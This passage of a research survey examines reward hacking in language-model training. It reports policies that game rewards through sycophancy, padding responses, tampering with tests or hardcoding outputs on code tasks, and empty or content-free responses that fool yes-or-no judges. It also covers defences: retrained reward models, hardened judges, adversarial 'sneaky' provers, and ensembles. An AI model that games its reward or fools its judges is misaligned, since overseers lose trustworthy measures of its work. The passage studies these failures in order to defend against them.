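Beigi and colleagues compared the Auditor with two ways of retraining the reward model, Adv-RM and retraining on the exploits their own Hacker had found. They measured how often a policy gave in when a user disputed a correct answer (sycophancy), how long its responses were, and how often it cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the tests or hardcoding the expected outputs. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

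| Training | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's exploits removed 73% of the rise in sycophancy that the original reward model had caused, 79% of the rise in length and 46% of the rise in cheating. Each of these policies was newly trained against a finished reward model, so known exploits became less common even though a new policy could have rediscovered them. This result is more favourable than the one from Dynalize, but Beigi and colleagues mainly counted known exploits and did not list new ones.

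The Auditor did better on all three measures. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to retraining being a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor checks every response throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen while the final policy trains, so at that stage it adapts no more than a retrained reward model does. It had an advantage earlier, because it trained through many exchanges with the Hacker while the reward model was retrained once on the results. A fairer comparison would retrain the reward model just as often. Beigi and colleagues also did not train a new Hacker against the finished Auditor, which would have been the most demanding new attack.

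They tested new kinds of exploit by training the Auditor on one problem and using it on another. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average length from 347 to 178 tokens, while one trained on length cut it to 162. The sycophancy Auditor lowered cheating on code only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code lowered it to 19.6%. Protection transferred well between the two conversational problems but poorly to coding. No one has run the same experiment on a retrained reward model, leaving one kind of exploit out of the data and checking whether a new policy finds it.

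## Yes-or-no judges retrained on inputs that fooled them

Some training runs take their reward from a language model judge that reads the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, then outputs yes or no for whether the response is correct. When researchers retrain a judge on responses that fooled it, the correct label for those responses is almost certainly "no". This makes memorization easier to measure than in a preference reward model.

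### How a wrong "yes" affects training

A simple program can also compare a response with the reference answer, but it is rigid. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that such programs rejected about 14% of correct mathematical answers, usually because of differences in format. A language model copes better with unusual formats, but it also accepts some wrong responses. The share it accepts is its false-positive rate:

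$$\text{FPR} = P(\text{the judge outputs yes} \mid \text{the response is wrong})$$

A judge that approves 20 out of 1,000 wrong responses has a false-positive rate of 2%.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts, one in which training largely tolerates false positives and one in which it amplifies them. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the outcome depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can trigger the error. When experimenters flipped the reward on a random 40% of questions, one model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 76% to 72%. When a checker accepted every response that contained a certain word, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% with a correct checker.

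Many of these runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and compares their rewards. Response $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a policy writes four responses to a question it cannot solve. Three are genuine but wrong attempts with a reward of 0. The fourth is empty, but the judge accepts it, so its reward is 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, which gives the empty response an advantage of 1.7 and each genuine attempt −0.6. Training then pushes the policy towards empty responses.

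In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report discovering the problem when one of their runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of generic opening phrases with no solution following, yet the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept approving them. The researchers then tested ten short, content-free responses on five sets of questions. The same judge accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time.

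### Opening sentences as negative examples

Zhao and colleagues built a more robust judge, called Master-RM, starting with 160,000 examples that an earlier team had used to train a judge. They took 20,000 of the questions, had a language model write a new solution to each, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as wrong. These sentences typically introduce a plan without giving an answer. None of the ten test responses appeared in this set. They then fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples.

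The smaller Master-RM had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% on the ten test responses, with a worst case of 2.9%. The larger one did slightly worse, at 0.8% and 5.4%. Some of the test responses were single punctuation marks, which look nothing like an opening sentence, so the training carried over to somewhat different inputs. The training also did little harm to ordinary judgement, since the smaller model agreed with human labels almost exactly as often as the earlier team's judge.

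But most of the robustness came from the 160,000 ordinary examples. The earlier judge was built on the same 7-billion-parameter base model but was not trained on the extra sentences. Its average false-positive rate was already 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) later tested both judges on a much larger pool of short responses. It used a strict standard, counting a question as a failure if any response in the pool got a "yes". Master-RM failed on between 2.3% and 9.6% of questions, depending on the test set, and the earlier judge on between 2.3% and 10.8%. Master-RM's extra 20,000 training examples had nearly eliminated the known attacks but reduced failures on the later ones by about one point at most. Both judges rejected everything when Li and colleagues attached the same texts to a plausible wrong solution instead of using them alone.

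### Plain and balanced fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also ran the experiment that measures memorization most directly. They used an automated search to collect short texts that fooled general-purpose models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and fine-tuned judges to reject them. One of these judges, Omni-Judge, is based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on 265 texts found with Llama models and tested it on 572 found with Qwen and Gemma models.

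Each judge trained on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the other half mixed ordinary wrong answers with the exploit texts, which appeared either alone or inside a plausible solution. Li and colleagues sorted the 265 exploit texts into nine types. Two types accounted for 230 of the texts, while the five rarest had two each. Plain fine-tuning draws exploit texts at random, so the common types dominate. Balanced fine-tuning picks a type at random and then a text of that type, which raises each rare type's share of the draws from under 1% to 11%.

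The table shows the share of questions on which at least one text in the pool fooled the judge.

| Judge | Fine-tuning | Training texts | Held-out texts | Newly found texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | None | 99.1% | 30.4% | – |
| Omni-Judge | Plain | 0.0% | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge | Balanced | 0.2% | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 99.4% | 98.3% | – |
| Qwen3-30B | Plain | 3.7% | 0.4% | 10.3% |
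| Qwen3-30B | Balanced | 3.8% | 0.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | None | 4.8% | 1.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | Plain | 1.7% | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | Balanced | 2.9% | 0.6% | – |

With plain fine-tuning, Omni-Judge learned to reject every training text but did no better on the held-out ones. Its failure rate on held-out texts was 30.4% with no defence, 32.3% after plain fine-tuning and 10.0% with balancing, so balancing removed about two thirds of the undefended judge's failures. Li and colleagues use 32.3% as the starting point in their abstract but 30.4% in their list of contributions.

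The averages hide large differences between the four test sets. AIME, MATH and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, and MultiRLVR covers many subjects.

| Test set | No fine-tuning | Plain | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| MATH | 23.3% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| GSM8K | 62.3% | 40.3% | 7.0% |
| MultiRLVR | 34.0% | 71.7% | 17.0% |

Plain fine-tuning generalized to some held-out texts, reducing failures by about a third on both MATH and GSM8K, but failures doubled on MultiRLVR. Nearly all the MultiRLVR failures came from texts that mimic part of the judge's own instructions. The training pool contained only two texts of that type, and the judge became more vulnerable to this kind of exploit after fine-tuning.

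The results also depended on which texts the researchers chose. When they used ten texts covering all nine types, the held-out rate fell to 4.0%. With fifty texts it rose to 99.9%, even though the judge still rejected nearly all the training texts. Adding exploit pairs didn't reliably help in Adv-RM either. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to imbalance, since 41 of the fifty texts came from two types. But the two most common types made up an even larger share of the full pool, and plain fine-tuning on that pool gave a rate of only 32%, so imbalance can't be the whole explanation. The researchers did only one training run at each sample size, so chance may account for part of the result.

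Grouping the texts automatically did not work either. Li and colleagues tried grouping them by wording and by which questions each text affected, and both methods produced held-out rates above 96%. People created the nine types that did work by reading about a hundred of the texts and writing rules to sort them. A developer who misses an important type would presumably lose some of the benefit.

### Judges that needed no balancing

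The two Qwen judges generalized to the held-out texts after plain fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-RLVR, the earlier team's judge from the Master-RM comparison, had few failures to begin with. Qwen3-30B is more informative because its failure rate on those texts fell from 98.3% to 0.4%.

The memorized gain, which is the improvement on training examples minus the improvement on unseen ones, was about −2 points for Qwen3-30B. For Omni-Judge it was about 101 points with plain fine-tuning and 78 with balancing. Omni-Judge's figures are high partly because it failed on only 30% of questions with the held-out texts before training, so even a perfect defence would have had a memorized gain of 69 points. The held-out texts also came from different model families, so they differ from the training texts more than an ordinary test set would.

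Li and colleagues attribute the contrast between judges to differences in their training pools. Texts that imitate chat formatting made up 44% of the Llama pool, while no type of text reached 30% of the Qwen pools. This explanation is plausible, but the judges also differ in their base models and earlier training, and each trained only on texts found with its own model family. Fine-tuning Omni-Judge on the Qwen texts would help separate these explanations.

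A second search, using the same method on two of the original models, found 3,954 texts that the first had missed. Against these, the balanced Omni-Judge kept most of its advantage over the plain one. The Qwen judges did much worse than before, with failure rates of 8.8% and 10.3%. Part of that rise may come from the measure, because a question counts as a failure if even one text fools the judge, and the new pool is more than nine times as large as the one used to test the Qwen judges earlier.

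Li and colleagues also searched for exploits on the fine-tuned judges and found none in 50 attempts on Omni-Judge or in 807 on Qwen3-30B. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence, because the same kind of search had found only 35 genuine exploits before the defence, and each worked on just one question.

### Training new policies against a hardened judge

A policy trained against the finished judge is a more realistic attacker because it has to find exploits on its own. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen policy with half a billion parameters on 500 MATH problems, ten times with the original Qwen3-30B as the judge and ten times with the version that had gone through plain fine-tuning. They then repeated the experiment on GSM8K. Each run produced 8,000 responses, and a run counted as a collapse if the judge approved at least 200 wrong ones.

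| | MATH, original judge | MATH, fine-tuned judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that collapsed | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Median wrong responses approved | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Responses that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The policies mostly exploited the original judge with empty responses, which made up 88% of the wrong responses it approved. Across both datasets, the fine-tuned judge approved 74 empty responses, down from 11,594. Li and colleagues count this as generalization beyond the training texts. Many of those texts were only a few characters long, though, so an empty response may not have been very different from them.

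This is good evidence that a judge can learn more than the exploits it was shown, but it covers only one kind of collapse. In two of the ten MATH runs with the fine-tuned judge, responses still shrank to under 30 words on average by the end, although the judge approved few wrong ones.

The attacker was also weak. Li and colleagues trained a larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, against the original judge but not against the fine-tuned one. They also tried to compare plain and balanced fine-tuning by training a policy against the judge, but the result was inconclusive because the small policy never found Omni-Judge's weaknesses and training did not collapse even without a defence. The evidence that balancing helps therefore comes only from the tests with fixed pools.

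Those tests can fail to predict what happens in training. The pool of exploit texts fooled a judge called General-Verifier on fewer than 4% of questions, yet all five training runs that used the judge collapsed. When a response broke off before giving an answer, the judge supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the response. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge to recognize correct answers more accurately, and a policy then learned to exploit that judge too. A judge that gave its verdict without written reasoning showed no such problem in their experiments.

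### A verifier hardened over several rounds

Li and colleagues fine-tuned each judge once and left further rounds to future work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had already retrained a similar model over several rounds in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their verifier scores solutions to grade-school mathematics problems without seeing the reference answer. A larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions that the verifier scores highly. The prover earns reward for correct solutions in its "helpful" role and for incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role.

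Each round starts by training a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. Half of the solutions are correct. A new prover then trains against this verifier. The number of solutions per problem stays the same, so later verifiers have more varied training data but not more of it. This removes a complication in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, whose most successful reward models also had more data in later rounds.

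Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new provers solely to fool them, using three different reward formulas. Verifiers from later rounds generally took more training steps to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack on a verifier from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4.

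The solutions that did fool the verifier also changed. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single subtle flaw. People with limited time found the later ones harder to judge, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary reward model retraining. The prover had no assigned role and was trained only to raise the verifier's score, and its solutions then became training data for the next verifier. Overoptimization generally began later with each round, but the verifiers did not always become more robust to the other kinds of attack. Verifiers as large as the prover gained less from retraining than medium-sized ones.

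### Why mathematics may be an easier case

A response that contains no answer is wrong whatever the question. A judge can therefore handle every kind of content-free text with one rule, by looking for an answer and comparing it with the reference. Preference reward models have no equivalent rule, because many of their exploits are matters of degree, like the overused "Okay" in the Dynalize study. Preference labels are also less certain, and people disagreed with some of the Adv-RM labels.

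Mathematics also limits how much a policy can gain from an exploit. A correct answer already earns the full reward, so a policy that can solve the problem gains nothing more by fooling the judge. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the larger policy solved more problems and exploited the judge less. A preference score usually has no maximum, so even a policy that writes good answers can raise its score by exploiting the reward model.

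The weaknesses seem to carry over to reward models that give graded scores. Li and colleagues inserted texts found with a small Llama model into 100 poor responses and had a 70-billion-parameter reward model score them from 1 to 5. The share scoring at least 4 was 38% without the inserted texts and averaged 81% with the most effective text of each length. They did not retrain the reward model, so they did not test whether the defence carries over too. Kirchner and colleagues leave preference data to future work because their method needs reference answers to label the training solutions.

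*Gaia2* (2026) reports a case outside mathematics, in which an agent trained on search tasks learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code that confused the judge. Adding a check on output style stopped this without retraining. But these tasks still had a known correct action, which open-ended writing lacks.

For open-ended tasks, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical example in which a policy was trained with a weak judge. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. On 78% of prompts, though, other judges comparing responses without the rubric preferred the ones from the policy before training. The stronger judge had applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric left out some of what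 made a response good, and retraining a judge on its mistakes cannot correct those omissions.

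## Overfitting, early stopping and weight averaging inside reward models

Early stopping, softer labels and weight averaging all help image classifiers stay robust. Researchers have tried a version of each on reward models, mostly with ordinary preference data rather than collected exploits. Softer labels and averaging delayed overoptimization in these trials. Early stopping is the most dependable remedy for classifiers, but it has much weaker support for reward models.

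### Why a second epoch can hurt

Ouyang and colleagues warned that reward models overfit after a single epoch. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reproduced this overfitting in reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model to label the comparisons. The loss on held-out comparisons began to rise after one or two epochs.

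One proposed explanation for overfitting in reward models is that some comparisons are too rare for their noise to average out. Suppose response A deserves a score of 1 and response B a score of 0, so people prefer A 73% of the time. If the data contains 1,000 comparisons of the two, A wins about 731 of them, and training settles on a gap of about one point in A's favour. If the data contains only one comparison, there is a 27% chance that B won it. If B did win, training on that single result minimizes $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is B's score minus A's, and this loss keeps falling however large $z$ becomes.

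| B's score minus A's | Loss on the one training comparison | Average loss on new comparisons of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (the true gap) | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 3.66 |

The gradient shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so each further epoch widens the gap slightly. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write B. Overfitting is milder when the single comparison correctly favours A, but a gap of five points in A's favour still gives an average loss of 1.35 on new comparisons, more than twice the loss at the true gap.

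Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this with three responses, one of which appears in one comparison on average, regardless of the dataset's size. That response has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once and, if it does, a 27% chance of winning that comparison. So in roughly one dataset in ten, full training ranks this poor response first, and the loss on new comparisons can be arbitrarily large.

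The proof assumes that each response has its own adjustable score, but a real reward model shares its weights across all responses. Most pairs in real preference data also appear only once. "Rare" would therefore have to mean a rare kind of response, which the theory does not define.

The same simplified setting suggests why one epoch works. After a single gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. A response with one lucky win has a total of +1, while one that won 731 of 1,000 comparisons has +462, so one noisy result can no longer decide the ranking. But a good response with few comparisons also gets a low score, and the scores are still far from their true values.

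Held-out accuracy also falls with further training, though not by much. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 1-billion-parameter reward models on two collections of human preferences. Held-out accuracy peaked after one epoch, at 65% and 72%, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. They continued five runs to ten epochs, and the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, which they take as a sign that the model had memorized the comparisons.

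Training reward models for one epoch is not universal. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models apply rules to cases, allowed its reward models two epochs. Wolf and colleagues used five, as did Coste and colleagues. These few examples don't show what share of developers stop after one.

### Labels that change during training

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, iterative data smoothing, resembles the self-distillation that worked well for classifiers. After each epoch, the training program replaces every label $y$ with a mixture of the old label and the reward model's own prediction:

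$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $y$ starts at 1 if people preferred $y_1$ and at 0 if they preferred $y_2$. The experiments with language models used $\beta=0.7$. Suppose a comparison has the label 1, and after an epoch the reward model gives $y_1$ a 55% chance of being preferred. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.685. The loss for this comparison is now lowest at a gap of 0.78 points, so training no longer pushes the gap to grow without limit.

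The idea is that the reward model quickly learns what many comparisons support, so its predictions in those cases stay close to the evidence. For a rare comparison, the scores barely move and the label drifts towards 0.5, so training effectively ignores it.

With smoothing, the held-out loss kept falling until training converged. Part of that may be because Zhu and colleagues went back to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, a form of early stopping that makes a rising curve unlikely. They then trained 125-million-parameter policies. With the conventional reward model, true quality began to fall within a few thousand steps, while with the smoothed one it was still rising.

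The theory behind smoothing doesn't quite cover these experiments, because it requires labels to change very little over the whole of training, and with $\beta=0.7$ they change a great deal in one epoch. The equations have only one equilibrium, where every label is 0.5 and all scores are equal, so the method also depends on stopping the smoothing in time.

Smoothing could also undo the correction that retraining is meant to make. Exploit pairs are usually a small part of the retraining data, and a reward model that overrates an exploit starts out ranking them wrongly. Suppose that after the first epoch the model still gives the good response only a 20% chance of being preferred. With $\beta=0.7$, the label falls from 1 to 0.44, which slightly favors the exploit. Zhu and colleagues did not test exploit pairs, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

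### Stopping the reward model or stopping the policy

"Early stopping" can refer to two decisions in this literature. A developer can stop the reward model early by choosing one of its checkpoints before any policy trains on it. Or the developer can leave the reward model unchanged and stop training the policy before true quality starts to fall.

Stopping the reward model's training early corresponds to early stopping for an image classifier, because in both cases the model under attack stops training. Stopping the policy's training early only limits the attack, so the reward model's errors remain, and a longer run or a better optimizer may find them. Stopping the policy also requires a judge other than the reward model.

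Early stopping of the reward model did not prevent overoptimization in the experiments on smoothing. For both conventional training and smoothing, Zhu and colleagues trained policies only on the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, which is the usual standard for when to stop. The policy trained on the conventional reward model still overoptimized. Stopping may have delayed the decline, but they did not train a policy on a later, overfitted checkpoint for comparison.

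Validation loss may also be a poor basis for choosing a checkpoint. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and found that small differences in validation loss did not predict which ones a policy could exploit. The model with the highest loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. However, the study compared separate runs rather than epochs of the same run, and five models is a very small sample.

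### What to hold out

Ordinary test comparisons can miss a loss of robustness if they contain few exploits, as may have happened in the Dynalize study. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.5% of test pairs, and the reward model's accuracy on those pairs falls from 90% to 10%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points, which most developers would attribute to chance.

Test comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data and share its quirks, which is a less obvious problem. Verhoeven and colleagues measured what reward models memorize from a dataset. They trained the same model on 25 overlapping subsets, leaving each person's comparisons out of five of them. For each pair, they took the average probability that models trained on it gave to the human choice, and subtracted the average for models that were not. They then looked for features that predicted a large difference.

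In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors was which model had written each response, which has little to do with what makes a response good. The reward models learned to recognize the styles of models that people tended to like, and memorized the exceptions. In the other dataset, Community Alignment, one model wrote all the responses, and a strong predictor was whether a user belonged to a group of less-educated users. Nearly all the users in this group came from a second round of recruitment, and they did not differ noticeably from other users in their English or their topics.

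Both shortcuts can raise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but neither helps with a new policy, whose responses all come from one model. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend test sets that hold out whole groups of users or whole response models. Their findings are associations, and the estimates for single pairs are noisy because each pair was absent from only five training runs. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave much the same results.

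They also found that reward models applied simple rules, such as preferring the longer response, too widely on unseen pairs. The models tended to memorize pairs that broke these rules, such as those where people had chosen a one-word answer. Many exploit pairs used in retraining break such rules on purpose, for example by marking a padded answer as worse than a short one. If exploit pairs behave like the exceptions in this study, a reward model could memorize them one by one and go on rewarding length everywhere else.

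The study complicates the account based on rare comparisons, because memorization was greatest for pairs in which people had a strong preference, and these are usually easy. The reward models reduced their training loss by widening score gaps that already favored the preferred response. In PRISM the training loss explicitly required wider gaps on such pairs, but the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such requirement. Both accounts rely on the fact that the Bradley-Terry loss always falls as the gap widens, but they differ about which comparisons cause the problem.

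Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, put the advice about test sets into practice. They trained on responses from 17 language models and built four validation sets:

| | Responses from the 17 training models | Responses from four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | Same conditions as in training | Tests new response styles |
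| New prompts | Tests new prompts | Tests both at once |

The paper checks whether accuracy rises under the training conditions while it stalls or falls on the other three sets. It calls this over-optimization, but the pattern is closer to overfitting as Lambert defines it, since no policy is involved. The pattern is also fairly close to robust overfitting, except that nobody searches for inputs on which the reward model fails.

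Altering the responses is a more direct check. *reWordBench* (2025) measures how far a reward model's accuracy drops when its inputs are transformed. A model trained with a penalty based on paraphrases had the smallest drop. A stronger penalty also improved robustness to a transformation quite unlike paraphrasing, which is some evidence that the robustness transfers to new kinds of change. The benefit did not extend to safety questions, probably because the training data contained no explicit examples of them. *reWordBench* also warns against using the drop alone, because a reward model can be perfectly consistent and still judge badly.

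The reward model that ranks first on a test set may not be the best at picking responses, even when the test set is large and its responses are unfamiliar. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) ranked reward models on 92,000 comparisons between summaries from policies whose outputs were not in the training data. In one experiment, the second-ranked model picked better summaries than the first when each chose from up to 1,000 candidates.

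The most useful validation data for a reward model retrained on exploits would therefore be responses from policies trained to exploit it, with the prompts and at least one kind of exploit kept out of retraining. Validation on this data still only narrows down which candidates to test with a fresh attack.

### Averaging reward models from separate runs

WARM averages the weights of several trained reward models into a single one, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. Ramé and colleagues start all the models from the same pre-trained language model and train them on the same comparisons, but with different data orders, learning rates and dropout. They can also start each one from a different checkpoint of the earlier fine-tuning stage.

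Weight averaging works here because the reward models share a starting point, which keeps their weights close enough that interpolating between two of them gives a model at least as accurate as the two are on average. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually produces a useless network.

Ramé and colleagues tested how averaging affects memorization by swapping 25% of the training labels and training two reward models on the result. They compared averaging the two models' weights with an ensemble, which averages their scores. The weight average reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the ensemble and was slightly more accurate on new kinds of summary.

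They explain this with a simplified two-layer model. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a single training run learns to use feature $j$. With many runs, averaging the scores gives the feature a weight proportional to $p_j$, while averaging the network weights makes it proportional to $p_j^2$. Switching from score averaging to weight averaging therefore lowers the weight of a feature that 90% of runs learn from 0.90 to 0.81, but lowers that of a quirk that only 10% learn, perhaps because it helps to fit a few wrong labels, from 0.10 to 0.01.

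By the same formula, if every run learns to prefer longer summaries, then $p_j=1$ and averaging changes nothing. Ramé and colleagues warn that WARM would probably copy a preference for length that all the reward models share. Exploits that come from the preference data or the pre-trained model are likely to be shared in this way.

A policy trained for 3,500 steps on the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. Averaging ten postponed the decline in quality further but didn't raise the peak. Quality still fell eventually, so a developer using WARM would still need to stop training the policy before then.

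This result has some weaknesses. The language model that judged the winners had also labelled the training data, so the evaluation could share its biases. Because of cost, the ensembles contained only two reward models, and it is unclear how an ensemble of six would have done. When both methods used two models, weight averaging still did better than averaging the scores.

On unfamiliar summaries, all the combinations of two reward models had accuracies within about one percentage point of each other, even with a quarter of the labels swapped. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to expect such a large effect on the policy.

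Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from a single run, as is usual for image classifiers, but found less benefit because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar. They measured accuracy on comparisons, not resistance to exploitation by a policy. They suggest that WARM could support preferences that change over time, but they did not test it across retraining rounds. Wolf and colleagues found no clear benefit from weight averaging in that setting.

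### Ensembles that penalize disagreement

Unlike averaged weights, an ensemble can show where its members disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

Suppose four of the five give an exploit a score of 3 and the fifth gives it 8, while all five give a plain answer 3.5. The exploit ranks higher by mean score, 4 to 3.5, but the plain answer ranks higher by lowest score, 3.5 to 3. The plain answer also ranks higher if we subtract $\lambda=0.5$ times the variance from the mean, because the exploit's variance of 4 reduces its score to 2. If all five had given the exploit an 8, it would have ranked higher under every method.

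In simulations with 25% of the labels wrong, selecting the best of many responses by the mean score led to overoptimization, while the other two methods avoided it. All three methods still improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 75% with the noisy labels and up to about 30% with clean labels.

In PPO training, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing its variance prevented overoptimization with a KL penalty of only 0.01. A single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final quality. Coste and colleagues also extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps and found that quality stayed close to its peak with ensembles. They conclude that ensembles remove the need to stop the policy early, though they tested this with small reward models and one KL setting.

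They left open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep retraining on new data. The closest later evidence comes from Wolf and colleagues, who got mixed results with reward models from successive rounds.

### Keeping the scores centred

Hong and colleagues looked for the cause of overfitting inside the network. A reward model computes its score by multiplying the network's final internal representation of a response, $h$, by a list of output weights, $W$:

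$$r = \lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\psi$$

Here $\psi$ is the angle between the two. During training the length of $W$ stayed close to 1, so the loss could widen the reward gap between two responses only by changing their representations. The distance between the representations of the preferred and rejected responses grew steadily, and for some pairs it became very large. Hong and colleagues argue that this growth makes reward models overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

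Their remedy adds a penalty on the average score in each training batch of $B$ pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})+r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\right)^2$$

If the four scores in a batch of two pairs are 2, −1, 1 and −2, they average zero and the penalty is zero. If the first score is 10 instead, the average is 2 and the penalty is $4\lambda$. The penalty discourages a single extreme score, but it does not directly limit extremes that balance out, such as 10, −10, 10 and −10, which also average zero. It can affect the size of the gaps between scores only indirectly, through the weights that all responses share.

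It seems to help in practice. The lengths of the representations varied less, and accuracy improved on all four validation sets. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on difficult comparisons rose by more than 5%. A policy trained on that reward model wrote answers that were 40% shorter and did 7% better on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of chat models. Shorter answers with a higher win rate suggest that the policy was doing less to exploit a preference for length.

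The penalty probably doesn't stop reward models from learning the quirks of a dataset. Verhoeven and colleagues also used a penalty that keeps scores centred, and their reward models still memorized which language model had written a response. They didn't train a version without the penalty, so it may still have reduced the problem.

### Robustness over the course of reward model training

Researchers could plot the robust overfitting curve for a reward model by saving checkpoints throughout its training, training a new policy against each one with identical settings, and measuring each policy's true quality. The result would be close to robust overfitting if later checkpoints produced worse policies while the reward model kept improving on the exploits in its training data.

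None of the experiments above includes this curve. Zhu et al. plotted loss by epoch but trained policies only on the best checkpoint. Ramé et al. and Coste et al. tracked quality during policy training, after the reward model was finished.

Compute is one obstacle, since ten checkpoints with three random seeds each would take thirty policy runs. Best-of-n sampling would need much less. The policy never changes, so researchers could generate the candidate responses and collect their gold scores once, then use each checkpoint to select among them. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and rescoring them with another small reward model would add only part of that. However, best-of-n is a weaker search than PPO, so a flat curve would not rule out that a trained policy could find more exploits in the later checkpoints.
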